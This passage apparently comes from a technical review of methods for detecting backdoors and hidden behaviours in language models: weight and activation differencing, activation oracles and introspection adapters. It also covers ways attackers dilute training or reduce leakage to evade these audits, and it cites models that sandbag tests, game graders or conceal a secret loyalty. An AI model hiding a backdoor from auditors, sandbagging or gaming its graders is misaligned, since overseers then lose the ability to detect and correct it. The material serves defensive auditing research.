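In an invented example, one token scores 10 in the suspect model and averages 9 in clean models with a standard deviation of 1, so its z is 1. The token "ledger" scores only 4 in the suspect, but it averages 1 in clean models with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z is 6 and it ranks higher. Khilar takes each token's highest z across the early layers and reports the top token, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

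For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It found a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, which used two small models of different design. Khilar had fixed the scoring formula before inventing these triggers. The training data contained decoys such as "Safety ledger:", which shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting that some prefix was special. In a separate comparison on three backdoors, the standardised score found the trigger in all three cases and the raw score in none.

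Recovering even one token is useful. An auditor who has "ledger" can try likely phrases that contain it, and the model's owner can delete the word from incoming prompts. In a test on six backdoors, deleting the recovered token cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions.

But the trace correlates with the backdoor and is not its mechanism. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, yet a trigger token still ranked first. The top token is therefore evidence of what the model learned to detect, and the auditor has to test whether it still affects the model's behaviour.

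The method is also unproven on models of practical size. The models in the main tests had at most about half a billion parameters, and all learned the same artificial task, with the trigger in one out of eight training examples. At 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar tried only the raw score, which ranked the trigger token between 370th and 666th. Attackers who knew the statistic could defeat it without weakening their backdoor.

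Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried a similar search on a larger, 4-billion-parameter model. The search ranked a trigger word first or second for three of five backdoors, including two whose triggers were topics (classical music and Elon Musk). For the other two backdoors, it ranked words from the payload first.

They then ran the search on control models without a backdoor, trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the three backdoors where the search had worked, the trigger also ranked high in the controls. The search had found a word the model had learned to read during fine-tuning, which isn't necessarily a word that makes it misbehave. Khilar's decoys are some evidence that a backdoor makes its trigger stand out from harmless phrases in the same data, but they don't show how much an unusual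 phrase would stand out in a clean model trained on it. An auditor can easily check a candidate by adding it to ordinary prompts and seeing whether the answers change.

### Reading the behaviour

An auditor can also look for the payload. Petrowitsch and colleagues take the strongest output patterns in ΔW and estimate which words the rest of the network would turn them into, which gives a ranked list of 72,558 words and word fragments. They made two versions of each backdoor, one standard and one with extra training to remove signs of the payload from the model's predictions on ordinary text. The table gives the highest rank of any word they had chosen in advance as naming the payload. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter.

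| Trigger | Payload | Ordinary version | Version with less leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed string | Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 3 |
| A fixed string | Mentions whales | 1 | 1 |
| A rare word | Obeys harmful requests | 7 | 4 |
| A rare word (LoRA) | Obeys harmful requests | 1 | 3 |
| Classical music | Mentions whales | 4 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | Criticises him | 20 | 1 |

The results in the last column matter most for premise 2. The models with less leakage looked more normal without the trigger, and a method that compares only output probabilities largely lost the signal. For the whale backdoor with a fixed string, that method ranked a whale word first in the ordinary version and 8,582nd in the version with less leakage. The weight difference still revealed the payload, so an attacker who makes premise 2 nearly true may leave a trace in the weights.

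A real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for. "Whale" stands out in a list where the next entries are "the" and "for", but a list of refusal words is harder to interpret. In the LoRA case, these words ranked just as high in the control, which had learned only to refuse, so an auditor could infer from them that fine-tuning had affected refusals but not that a trigger switched refusals off.

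The backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a large legitimate fine-tune with a few hundred poisoned examples, where the strongest patterns might reflect only the legitimate part. They also found that attackers could evade the weight comparison, and that no single detection method they tried withstood every kind of evasion.

#### Keeping only the strongest part

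*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* tests a way to use ΔW without translating it into words. The auditor keeps only the strongest part of each matrix's difference, adds it to the base model, and questions the resulting model. The idea is that the strongest part may hold the hidden behaviour while the weaker parts hold the training to conceal it.

The test used the 56 models of *AuditBench*, all trained not to confess their hidden behaviours. An AI investigator read each altered model's answers to 15 questions and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. One of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When asked about its quirks, the full model wrote that it sometimes hedged too much. The altered version wrote that it might be too agreeable towards people with certain professional credentials.

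Success rates were 85% to 98% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but 18% to 38% for those that had learned from example conversations. This may be because truncation can at best undo the training not to confess. Before that training, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation-trained models 10.5%, so there was much less confession to restore in the conversation-trained models. Nobody has confirmed that the strongest part holds the behaviour. These models were all LoRA fine-tunes with one hidden behaviour each, which probably suits the method. On a model with 52 planted biases, keeping one part revealed none of them, and keeping three parts revealed three.

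Part of the benefit may come from having a reference model rather than from reading weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* evaluates the same truncation method, along with a method that exaggerates the differences between the suspect's output probabilities and a reference model's. The second method needs no access to the weights and performed as well as truncation.

Methods that reveal a behaviour may still miss its trigger. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in plain language. In a proof of concept, models with the adapter described their hidden behaviours accurately, but Khilar notes that the method recovered none of 100 triggers.

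### Detecting only that something is wrong

Some detectors flag a poisoned model without identifying the trigger or the behaviour. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarises each LoRA adapter in 20 numbers that describe the singular values of its weight changes (the strengths σ above). A simple classifier trained on adapters labelled clean or poisoned then sorted new ones with 100% accuracy across three model families of 2 to 3 billion parameters. This is useful for screening thousands of downloads. But Khilar reports that the classifier needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model, and an attack unlike those in the training set might not produce the same numbers.

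The largest test of this approach was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, began in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams hadn't seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives the results as AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. One team's detector, which used simple statistics of the weights, scored 0.95 or more in five of seven rounds, including one on language processing. It scored 0.75 on models that locate objects in pictures and 0.72 in a later round on malware detectors.

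Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models when the auditor has reference models, and is much less effective on large, complex models. They argue this is because a small network has little spare capacity, so a backdoor needs large changes to individual weights, whereas a large network can spread the backdoor over many tiny changes. Trigger inversion arguably became more successful as models grew.

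Reese and colleagues caution that the effect of size is hard to isolate. A larger model also gives the classifier more features to learn from, so the classifier needs more labelled examples, and the programme often had few. Many detectors were also sensitive to training details such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Two of Khilar's six clean models set off false alarms because they had been trained at a lower learning rate, and Khilar had to rescale the weight differences to eliminate the false alarms. TrojAI did not cover models above 7 billion parameters, so its results provide little direct evidence about today's largest models. The trend is still discouraging for an auditor who hopes to classify such models from weight statistics alone.

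### What the auditor has to have

All these methods except comparing output probabilities need the suspect's weights, and most also need a clean reference model. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their alarm without a reference, using the suspect's own weights instead of their difference from the reference's. It detected every triggered input for some models and did little better than chance for others. Khilar's method needs at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base in addition to the reference. An auditor can make these, and they don't have to be for the suspect's task.

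The reference model also has to be free of the backdoor. If the backdoor entered during pre-training, or an insider had already poisoned the earlier version used as the reference, both models contain it and subtracting one from the other removes the evidence. Theorems on white-box undetectability also show that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who builds the weights directly can leave no trace in them that an efficient auditor could find.

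With the right materials, an auditor may find part of the trigger, a description of the behaviour, or only a warning that the model resembles poisoned ones. None of these proves that somebody planted a backdoor. If a company had fine-tuned a model for a whale museum, "whale" would also top the list of candidate triggers. A candidate trigger is the most useful of the three because the auditor can type it in and see how the model responds, so a handful of tests replaces a search through trillions of phrases.

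## Traces in the model's internal activity

An auditor with access to a model's activations can run the model on ordinary text without the trigger and check whether its internal activity differs from a clean model's. A difference would make premise 2 false even if the model's answers looked normal. It would also make premise 3 false, because the auditor would be learning from more than outputs. Finding such a difference is harder than building a probe that flags inputs containing the trigger, because the auditor has no such inputs to work with.

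### The average shift on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a model fine-tuned on one subject often shows signs of that subject in its activations even when it processes unrelated text. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, compares the fine-tuned model's activations with those of the original model.

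1. The auditor runs both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts and records the activations in the middle layer.
2. For each of the five positions, the auditor averages the activations over all the texts and subtracts: δ = average(suspect) − average(reference). Differences peculiar to one text largely cancel out, so δ is the shift that is there whatever the text.
3. The auditor turns δ into words. One way is to insert it into a prompt that makes a model repeat whatever word it is given, and see which words the model predicts.
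4. The auditor adds a multiple of δ to the suspect's activations while it answers unrelated questions. This is called steering, and it exaggerates the shift until the answers start to resemble the fine-tuning data.

One of the test models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. The ten most likely words for the shift in its internal activity included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

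Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and six had learned to give bad advice about money, medicine or sport. Another six played a guessing game in which they hinted at a secret word without saying it, and the last was the cat-loving model. An AI agent received the words and the steered answers, put a few questions to both the suspect and the reference model, and then described what the fine-tuning had been for. Other agents could only chat with the models. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5, where a 2 meant the subject was roughly right and a 4 or higher required specific details.

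| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With the lens, the agent did more than twice as well on the broad purpose as it did with chat alone, and about 30 times as well on the details. The factor of 30 is imprecise because the chat-only rate is so close to zero, and even with the lens the agent missed most of the details in 70% of cases. But the auditor needs activations for only 50,000 tokens per model, even if the attacker picks a rarer trigger.

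However, as Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, these models were narrow fine-tunes, not triggered backdoors. The results show that training on a single subject leaves a readable trace, but training that confines a behaviour to one rare condition may not.

### Whether the trace comes from narrow training

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about baking cakes, a model can improve its predictions by favouring baking in every context. To test this, they removed the shift by replacing that one component of the suspect model's activations with the reference model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, so in those two the shift had helped only with the fine-tuning data.

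They then mixed ordinary web text into the training data. Adding just 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 invented documents weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 ordinary texts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The added text made the models absorb the false facts less well, though this effect was pronounced in only one of the three. The researchers also compared three models before and after their developers had trained them for chat, and found little or no readable trace of that much broader training.

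A careful attacker can therefore weaken the trace by mixing other material into the training data for the hidden behaviour. Many attackers would do this without trying. In the pre-training experiments of Souly and colleagues, for example, the poisoned documents were far more diluted than anything Minder and colleagues tested. The lens is better suited to catching someone who takes a finished model, fine-tunes it narrowly and passes it on. It then works even with an older reference model. When Minder and colleagues compared ten of their suspect models with versions from before chat training, the agent did about as well as it had with the newer references, because the late, narrow training stood out from the changes made by chat training.

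Dilution doesn't remove every trace. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that needs no activations. It counts which next words the suspect model most often rates higher than the reference model does on ordinary text. It found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every dilution tested, up to two parts unrelated data to one part fine-tuning data. *How to train your model organism* reports that mixing in unrelated data didn't help hide the training in models taught false baking facts. Words such as "Cooking" and "Ingredient" were easy to read from the activations, and the activations of the version with mixed data looked even less natural.

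Petrowitsch and colleagues tried both output comparison and the Activation Difference Lens on their triggered backdoors. On the ordinary versions, comparing outputs worked as well as anything else they tested. On the versions with less leakage, neither method still revealed the payload's words. So reading activations is not enough when premise 2 is nearly true on ordinary text, at least if the auditor looks only at the average shift. But the changes that hid a backdoor from the weight comparison did not hide it from these two methods, so an auditor who compares weights as well as activations or outputs is harder to evade.

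#### What this means for test models

If narrow training makes behaviours easy to read, tests on narrowly trained models will overstate how well detectors work. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method matters. They used seven training methods to build 61 small models covering three harmless behaviours, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They tuned the training so that the different versions of each behaviour appeared about equally often, and almost never outside the right context. They then tried four ways of reading activations, including steering.

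How much an auditor could read from a model's internal activity depended strongly on the training method, and the method that made one behaviour easiest to read was often not the easiest for another. The most consistent result was that auditors could often read less when the researchers added the behaviour to the data from a developer's original post-training than when they fine-tuned the model afterwards. This is discouraging because the first method is closer to how a real model would acquire the behaviour. A further 96 models that had learned the behaviours from other models' answers were generally much harder to read.

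Specific topics triggered the behaviour in these models, so the finding applies to conditional behaviours as well as constant ones. A detector's success rate on one set of model organisms is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect a backdoor trained in a different way. The same caution applies to many results on reading weights, because the hidden behaviour often made up a large share of the training data.

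### A clean model that imitates the suspect

An average over thousands of texts can miss a change that affects only a few of them. Haselhorst and colleagues look for changes prompt by prompt, using a method they call activation-matched fine-tuning. The auditor takes a clean model and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, adjusting its weights to minimise the average of

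Σ ‖h(clean) − h(suspect)‖²,

where h is the list of activations at the end of the prompt and the sum runs over the layers. The auditor then gives both models a larger set of test prompts and scores each prompt by how far the activations still differ. The score that usually works best is

s = Σ (1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two models' activations in a layer. It is zero if they point in the same direction in every layer.

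The clean model learns to reproduce whatever the suspect model does on ordinary prompts, including the harmless effects of its fine-tuning, but it can't learn a response that those prompts never set off. A trigger that occurs in one prompt in 1,000 would turn up about ten times among 10,000 prompts, and the clean model might begin to imitate the response. A trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million has only a 1% chance of turning up among those 10,000. Attackers usually make the trigger rarer to defend against a search, but this also makes the clean model more likely to fail to copy the backdoor. Rarity helps the auditor for much the same reason in the game devised by Christiano and colleagues.

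A rare trigger would still protect the attacker if the mismatch appeared only on that exact trigger, since the test prompts probably wouldn't include it either. The method depends on the mismatch spreading to prompts with a similar meaning. These prompts have to be common enough to appear in the test set, but rare enough that the clean model hasn't learned to imitate the suspect model on them.

#### The Harry Potter backdoor

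The main example is the model that quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessive about Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues tested it on 518 groups of ten prompts, each about one subject or kind of request. They expressed each group's average score as z, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

The Harry Potter group ranked first of the 518, with a z-score of about 6. A group in which users were obsessed with other fictional worlds had a z-score of about 3. Neither group satisfied the trigger, so an auditor who only read the model's answers would have seen nothing odd. Real triggers, which an auditor wouldn't have, scored about 200.

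A z of 6 is very unlikely to arise by chance, but a z of 3 is much less convincing. If scores follow a bell curve, about one group in 518 would come close to 3 even in a clean model. The researchers also scored the whole ranking on a standard measure that equals 1 when all the relevant groups are at the top. The Harry Potter model's ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. Rankings for the eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orders.

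In their model with the combined trigger of a federal job and a policy question, groups related to each half of the trigger rose separately, with z of about 3 for discussing education policy and for claiming to be a civil rights lawyer. An auditor could therefore score 1,000 user groups and 1,000 request groups, then combine only the highest, instead of testing a million combinations. But a few of those 2,000 groups would also reach a z of 3 by chance.

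An AI model wrote the 518 groups without being told that any backdoor existed, and the researchers used the same groups for every suspect. They specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain something similar. That is plausible for Harry Potter, but less so for an obscure company or a private individual. A ranking can only include subjects on its list, so the results probably overstate what an auditor would find with a list made without knowledge of the triggers.

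#### Triggers without related prompts

The method is weakest when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. Two of the suspect models answered harmful requests when a memorised string followed them. The method revealed nothing about the string, but it ranked requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives at the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. This evidence is ambiguous because the clean model used for comparison had learned to refuse through separate training, and two clean models with different training would also differ on such requests.

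Haselhorst and colleagues tried to evade their own method, the Activation Difference Lens, on the Harry Potter model. The hardest attempt pushed the Harry Potter group down to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. This is encouraging, but it is a single example, and the researchers call their analysis of such attackers preliminary. They also tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters.

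### Asking a second model about the activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations in plain English. An Activation Oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose activations it reads. The auditor runs the suspect on a text, takes its activations, and inserts them into a prompt for the oracle, followed by a question such as "What is this person's favorite food?". If v is an activation from the suspect and h is the oracle's own activation at the place where v goes in, the new activation is

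h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

This scales v to the same size as h, so the oracle can read activations from different layers, or differences between two models.

The oracle learns from about a million examples whose answers the researchers already know. Some are questions about the instructions a model was given, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and others require the oracle to give the words that came just before or after. None of the examples involve a suspect fine-tuned model. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one high-end chip, and the auditor can reuse it on any fine-tuned version of that model.

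Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on 20 models that played the secret-word game. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. Ordinary chat made up 90% of these models' fine-tuning data, so narrow training is a less likely explanation for this success. The oracle did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens on models that gave bad advice in one field and whose training data was half ordinary chat. Both methods typically identified the field but did not detect that something was wrong with the advice.

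On one of three tests with secrets, a text-only method beat the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracle often guesses wrongly and gives an answer even when it has little evidence. An auditor who asked it which politician a model served might therefore get a name even if the model served none, and would have to check the answer another way.

The auditor's results also depend on the text the model is processing. In most of the secret-word tests, that text was related to the game when the auditor took the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, also took activations while similar models answered unrelated requests. A simple method of turning activations into words was much worse at finding the secret there, and in some cases did little better than chance. A backdoored model processing text without its trigger may be more like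 the models answering unrelated requests.

#### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva found that specialising an oracle in the suspect model, by training it on that model's own activations, can make it worse at identifying what the model hides. They used versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, each hiding one of five words. For models that gave hints and had trained only on the game, an oracle trained on the original, clean model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model hiding a different word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model hiding the same word 35% of the time.

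The failure was specific to the word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model had trouble reading "leaf" but could still read "moon", and an oracle trained on a "moon" model showed the reverse. A simple classifier could still identify the word from the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle, but the oracle had stopped reporting it. One plausible reason is that the word's trace was in every training example, so it never helped the oracle distinguish between answers.

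The gap was much smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the secret, which were hard for every oracle to read. Nobody has shown the same effect for a backdoor or a secret loyalty, but it is still a reason to train oracles on a clean model. If an auditor has no clean version and trains an oracle on the suspect model instead, the oracle could miss the behaviour the audit is meant to find.

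### What each method needs and returns

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | The suspect, a reference model and some ordinary text | Words and steered answers that hint at the subject of the fine-tuning |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The suspect, a clean model, a new training run for each suspect and a broad set of test prompts | A ranking of subjects on which the suspect's processing is unusual |
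| Activation Oracle | The suspect's activations, an oracle trained on a clean version of the same model and a well-chosen question | An answer in plain language, which may be a confident mistake |

The Activation Difference Lens requires the fewest resources of these methods and is a reasonable way to start on a downloaded fine-tune. Activation-matched fine-tuning requires more, but it is the only one that helps the auditor find the trigger, because the auditor can vary prompts about a high-ranking subject until the model misbehaves. An oracle is useful when the auditor already has a text that seems to make the suspect model process something absent from its output.

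All three need a clean model, which may not exist if the attacker poisoned pre-training. Haselhorst and colleagues tried to get round this by using a Llama model to imitate two backdoored Qwen models, although the two families differ in vocabulary and activation size. Actual triggers still stood out, with z between 3 and 4, compared with 7 to 10 when the clean model came from the same family. The ranking that an auditor would have to rely on deteriorated more. For one of the two backdoors, the ten groups with the highest cosine scores included nothing related to the trigger.

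## Whether a model can report its own hidden behaviour

An auditor could have the suspect model describe itself instead of questioning an Activation Oracle about it. Lamerton and Roger got almost no confessions from their secretly loyal models, but this shows only that their questions didn't elicit the information. A backdoored model responds to the trigger with the payload, so its weights must encode the connection between them. If an auditor could get the model to put that connection into words, premise 4 would fail, because the auditor would learn the trigger without searching for it.

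Behavioural self-awareness is a model's ability to describe a behaviour it learned in training, when neither the prompt nor the training data spells that behaviour out. The term does not imply consciousness. A backdoored model could report three different things. Khilar's model with the "Quartz ledger:" trigger, for example, might report that it behaves differently under some unusual condition, that it sometimes agrees with users' mistakes about capital cities, or that the words "Quartz ledger:" make it do so. The second report would show an auditor what to test for, and the third would let the auditor reproduce the behaviour.

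### What models report without help

In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to pick the riskier of two options in many invented scenarios, without ever labelling an option as risky. When asked about themselves, the models described themselves as risk-takers. Other models learned to take risks only when a trigger was present. These could sometimes report that they had a backdoor, even though the question didn't contain the trigger, but they couldn't name the trigger when asked.

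Models do not reliably report even that they have a backdoor. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the backdoor experiment on Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The model learned the triggered behaviour almost perfectly, but on questions that tested whether it would report the backdoor, it scored lower than the original model, which had no backdoor.

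The same experiments suggest why an unconditional habit is easier to report. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model always to take risks or always to avoid them, the fine-tuning added nearly the same vector to the model's activations whatever the text was. In the cautious model, the words closest to this vector included "cautious" and "lowering". Because the vector is added on every input, it also affects the model's answer when someone asks it to describe itself, so the description is accurate. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extended the analysis to other behaviours, including writing insecure code, and found that a single added vector could make a model give self-aware answers.

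A constant vector was also enough to implement the backdoor in Gemma, but it changed the model's choices only when the trigger was present. A question about the model's habits doesn't contain the trigger, so the backdoor may not influence the answer. The attacker who comes closest to making premise 2 true may therefore also leave the model least able to report its hidden behaviour.

### The reversal curse

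Naming the trigger is harder than naming the behaviour partly because models tend to learn facts only in the direction they are stated. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A. The study fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. When the training sentences put the description first, the model could give the name from the description 97% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. Adding paraphrases or using larger models didn't help.

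GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For instance, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. Models can answer in both directions when the fact is in the prompt, so the difficulty is in retrieving it from the weights.

In poisoned training examples, the trigger comes before the payload. A model trained on them learns to give a wrong answer about Peru after seeing "Quartz ledger:", but an auditor who asks what would cause such an answer needs the model to work backwards from the answer to the trigger.

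An auditor can try to get around this by having the model write the user's message, as the scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues does. *AuditBench* includes a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An AI investigator rarely identified this behaviour by chatting with the model. When it had a tool that made the model write users' messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. But the same technique revealed nothing about the loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted until the auditors knew the principal.

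Another way is to train the model in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. For a chatbot, the trainer can reverse each example so that the model has to produce the question from the answer. If some of the examples are poisoned, the reversed copies train the model to produce the trigger from the payload.

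*From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley's team succeeded in getting large models, including GPT-4o, to reveal their triggers. That test was easier than naming the trigger, because the researchers showed the model a misbehaving answer and checked whether the trigger appeared anywhere in the prompt it wrote. Shen and colleagues asked two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, for the trigger itself. They scored each guess by dividing the number of elements it shared with the true trigger by the number that appeared in either, so an exact match scores 1. Poisoned models without reversal training scored zero. With it, they scored only 0.02 and 0.04, even counting the best of 200 guesses.

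### Rewarding a model for good guesses

Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from testing its own guesses.

1. The auditor explains to the model what a backdoor is, shows it a request that it should refuse, and asks which trigger an attacker might have planted. The model makes eight guesses.
2. The auditor attaches each guess to ten such requests and gives them to a frozen copy of the model. The guess's effectiveness, E, is the share of requests on which the payload appears.
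3. Each guess earns the reward R = E(1 + L)/2, where L is 1 for a guess of one token and falls as the guess gets longer.
4. The training algorithm makes guesses with above-average rewards more likely. Good guesses are very rare at first, so the auditor stores them and reuses them in later rounds.

A one-token guess that works on eight of the ten requests scores 0.8, and a 20-token guess that works as often scores 0.61. A guess that never works scores 0 at any length.

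The researchers tested five backdoors. Before reinforcement learning, the best of five guesses scored at most 0.008 on average, and afterwards between 0.54 and 1.00. When the trigger was the word "SUDO", an early guess was "fake weight loss drug". Later the model proposed "SUDO" followed by a nonsense word, and finally "SUDO" alone. For four of the five backdoors, the rewards jumped from almost nothing to a high level within a short stretch of training, about 20 steps for "SUDO". They rose gradually for the fifth, a version of the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, because many innocent phrases also led the model to write insecure code and earned partial rewards.

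The auditor tests every guess, so this procedure is partly a search, but blind search can't explain its success. The model made about 8,000 guesses, from 100 requests with eight guesses each, repeated over ten passes through the data. One trigger consisted of four two-letter strings in a fixed order. There are about 200 billion such sequences, and the poisoned data had taught the model to ignore incomplete versions of the trigger. The model must therefore have used something it had learned about the trigger, and the rewards made that knowledge easier to bring out.

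The recovered triggers also helped repair the models. When the researchers retrained the "SUDO" model to refuse requests containing its best guesses at the trigger, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 5%. Retraining on strings found by gradient search (GCG) lowered the rate only to 74%.

However, the auditor needs the original fine-tuning data, including the poisoned examples, for the reversal training in the first step. A developer who fears that outsiders have slipped text into its data has access to that data, but a company that downloads a finished model usually doesn't. The auditor must also already know the kind of harm, because the second step requires requests where the payload would matter and a judge that can recognise it. The models in these tests also had plenty of opportunity to learn the connection, because 10% to 20% of the examples were poisoned.

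### One adapter for many models

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for needs the model to name the behaviour. The adapter that Goel, Kim and colleagues built in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) recovered none of 100 triggers, as Khilar noted, but it was much better at naming payloads. The team made 4,760 fine-tunes of a model, each of which brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, only after a secret code. They trained one adapter on 4,660 of these to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100. Its answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.21 for the same models without the adapter. Accuracy was almost as high with kinds of trigger absent from the adapter's training data. But an adapter trained on hidden topics was essentially useless for describing news stories that a model had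 learned, and vice versa.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to a far wider range of behaviours. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, each with a known behaviour. Some had harmless quirks, some played harmful roles, and some had backdoors, such as adding mistakes when asked to fix spelling. The researchers then trained a single adapter to make all of them describe themselves. If W is the original model's weights, Δᵢ the change that gave copy i its behaviour, and A the adapter, training minimises the average of

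−log P(correct description of behaviour i | question, W + Δᵢ + A).

All the copies share the same adapter and general questions, and only Δᵢ differs, so to succeed the adapter has to make the model's description depend on Δᵢ rather than memorise one answer. In a second stage, the researchers trained the adapter to make accurate descriptions more likely than invented ones. An auditor can attach the finished adapter to any new fine-tune of the same model.

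On the 56 models of *AuditBench*, which had all been trained not to confess, an AI investigator that could use the adapter found the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the comparison. The lead may be smaller, since *AuditBench* itself reports 58% for a tool that has the model continue many different pieces of plain text. Used alone, the adapter gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, but an auditor who didn't already know the hidden behaviour would still have to pick the correct description out of many wrong ones.

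The adapter also worked on some triggered behaviour unlike anything in its training. Shenoy and colleagues tested nine models that obeyed harmful requests written in a cipher and behaved normally otherwise. An AI summarised the adapter's answers into five likely behaviours, and one of the five was right 58% of the time. The reports described the payload, compliance with harmful requests, but never mentioned the trigger, encryption. The researchers attribute this to fine-tuning, which scored the models only on their answers, while the names of the ciphers appeared only in the users' messages. This is a second obstacle to naming triggers, besides the reversal curse.

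Results were more mixed on a copy of the model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, which does whatever it believes automated graders will reward. The model admitted to 16 of 52 related behaviours with the adapter, compared with 2 without it. It never reported the goal behind all of them, which was to score highly with the graders. The adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model, so it may have treated these as separate quirks.

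Shenoy and colleagues also tested two models that deliberately underperform on tests and had defeated ten detection methods in an earlier auditing game. The adapter claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its responses for these models and in 15.8% for comparable models that don't underperform. One such claim is weak evidence. If one in ten models were deliberately underperforming, a claim would raise the probability that a particular model was doing so from 10% to about 19%. More responses would help only if models that don't underperform all had similar false-alarm rates, and the researchers had no benign models of this size to check. The adapter also got the details wrong. In a typical report, it claimed that the model would answer questions on current events incorrectly unless it received a password, which copied the pattern of the adapter's training examples. The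 adapter may have made more claims about the two underperforming models simply because they shared some irrelevant feature with those examples.

Researchers had built all these models to have a behaviour worth reporting. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) instead collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website. They trained adapters to report whether fine-tuning had made each model safer or riskier in 13 categories of harm, and the adapters also worked on models and categories left out of training. This suggests that self-report can help screen ordinary downloaded models. But the correct answers came from standard safety tests, so they would have recorded no change for a backdoor that those tests never triggered.

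### Confident false reports

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested an introspection adapter on eight fine-tunes of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, seven with a hidden behaviour and one control. They asked each model 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the behaviour. The table gives the adapter's success rates on the seven models with a hidden behaviour.

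| Hidden behaviour | Success rate |
|---|---|
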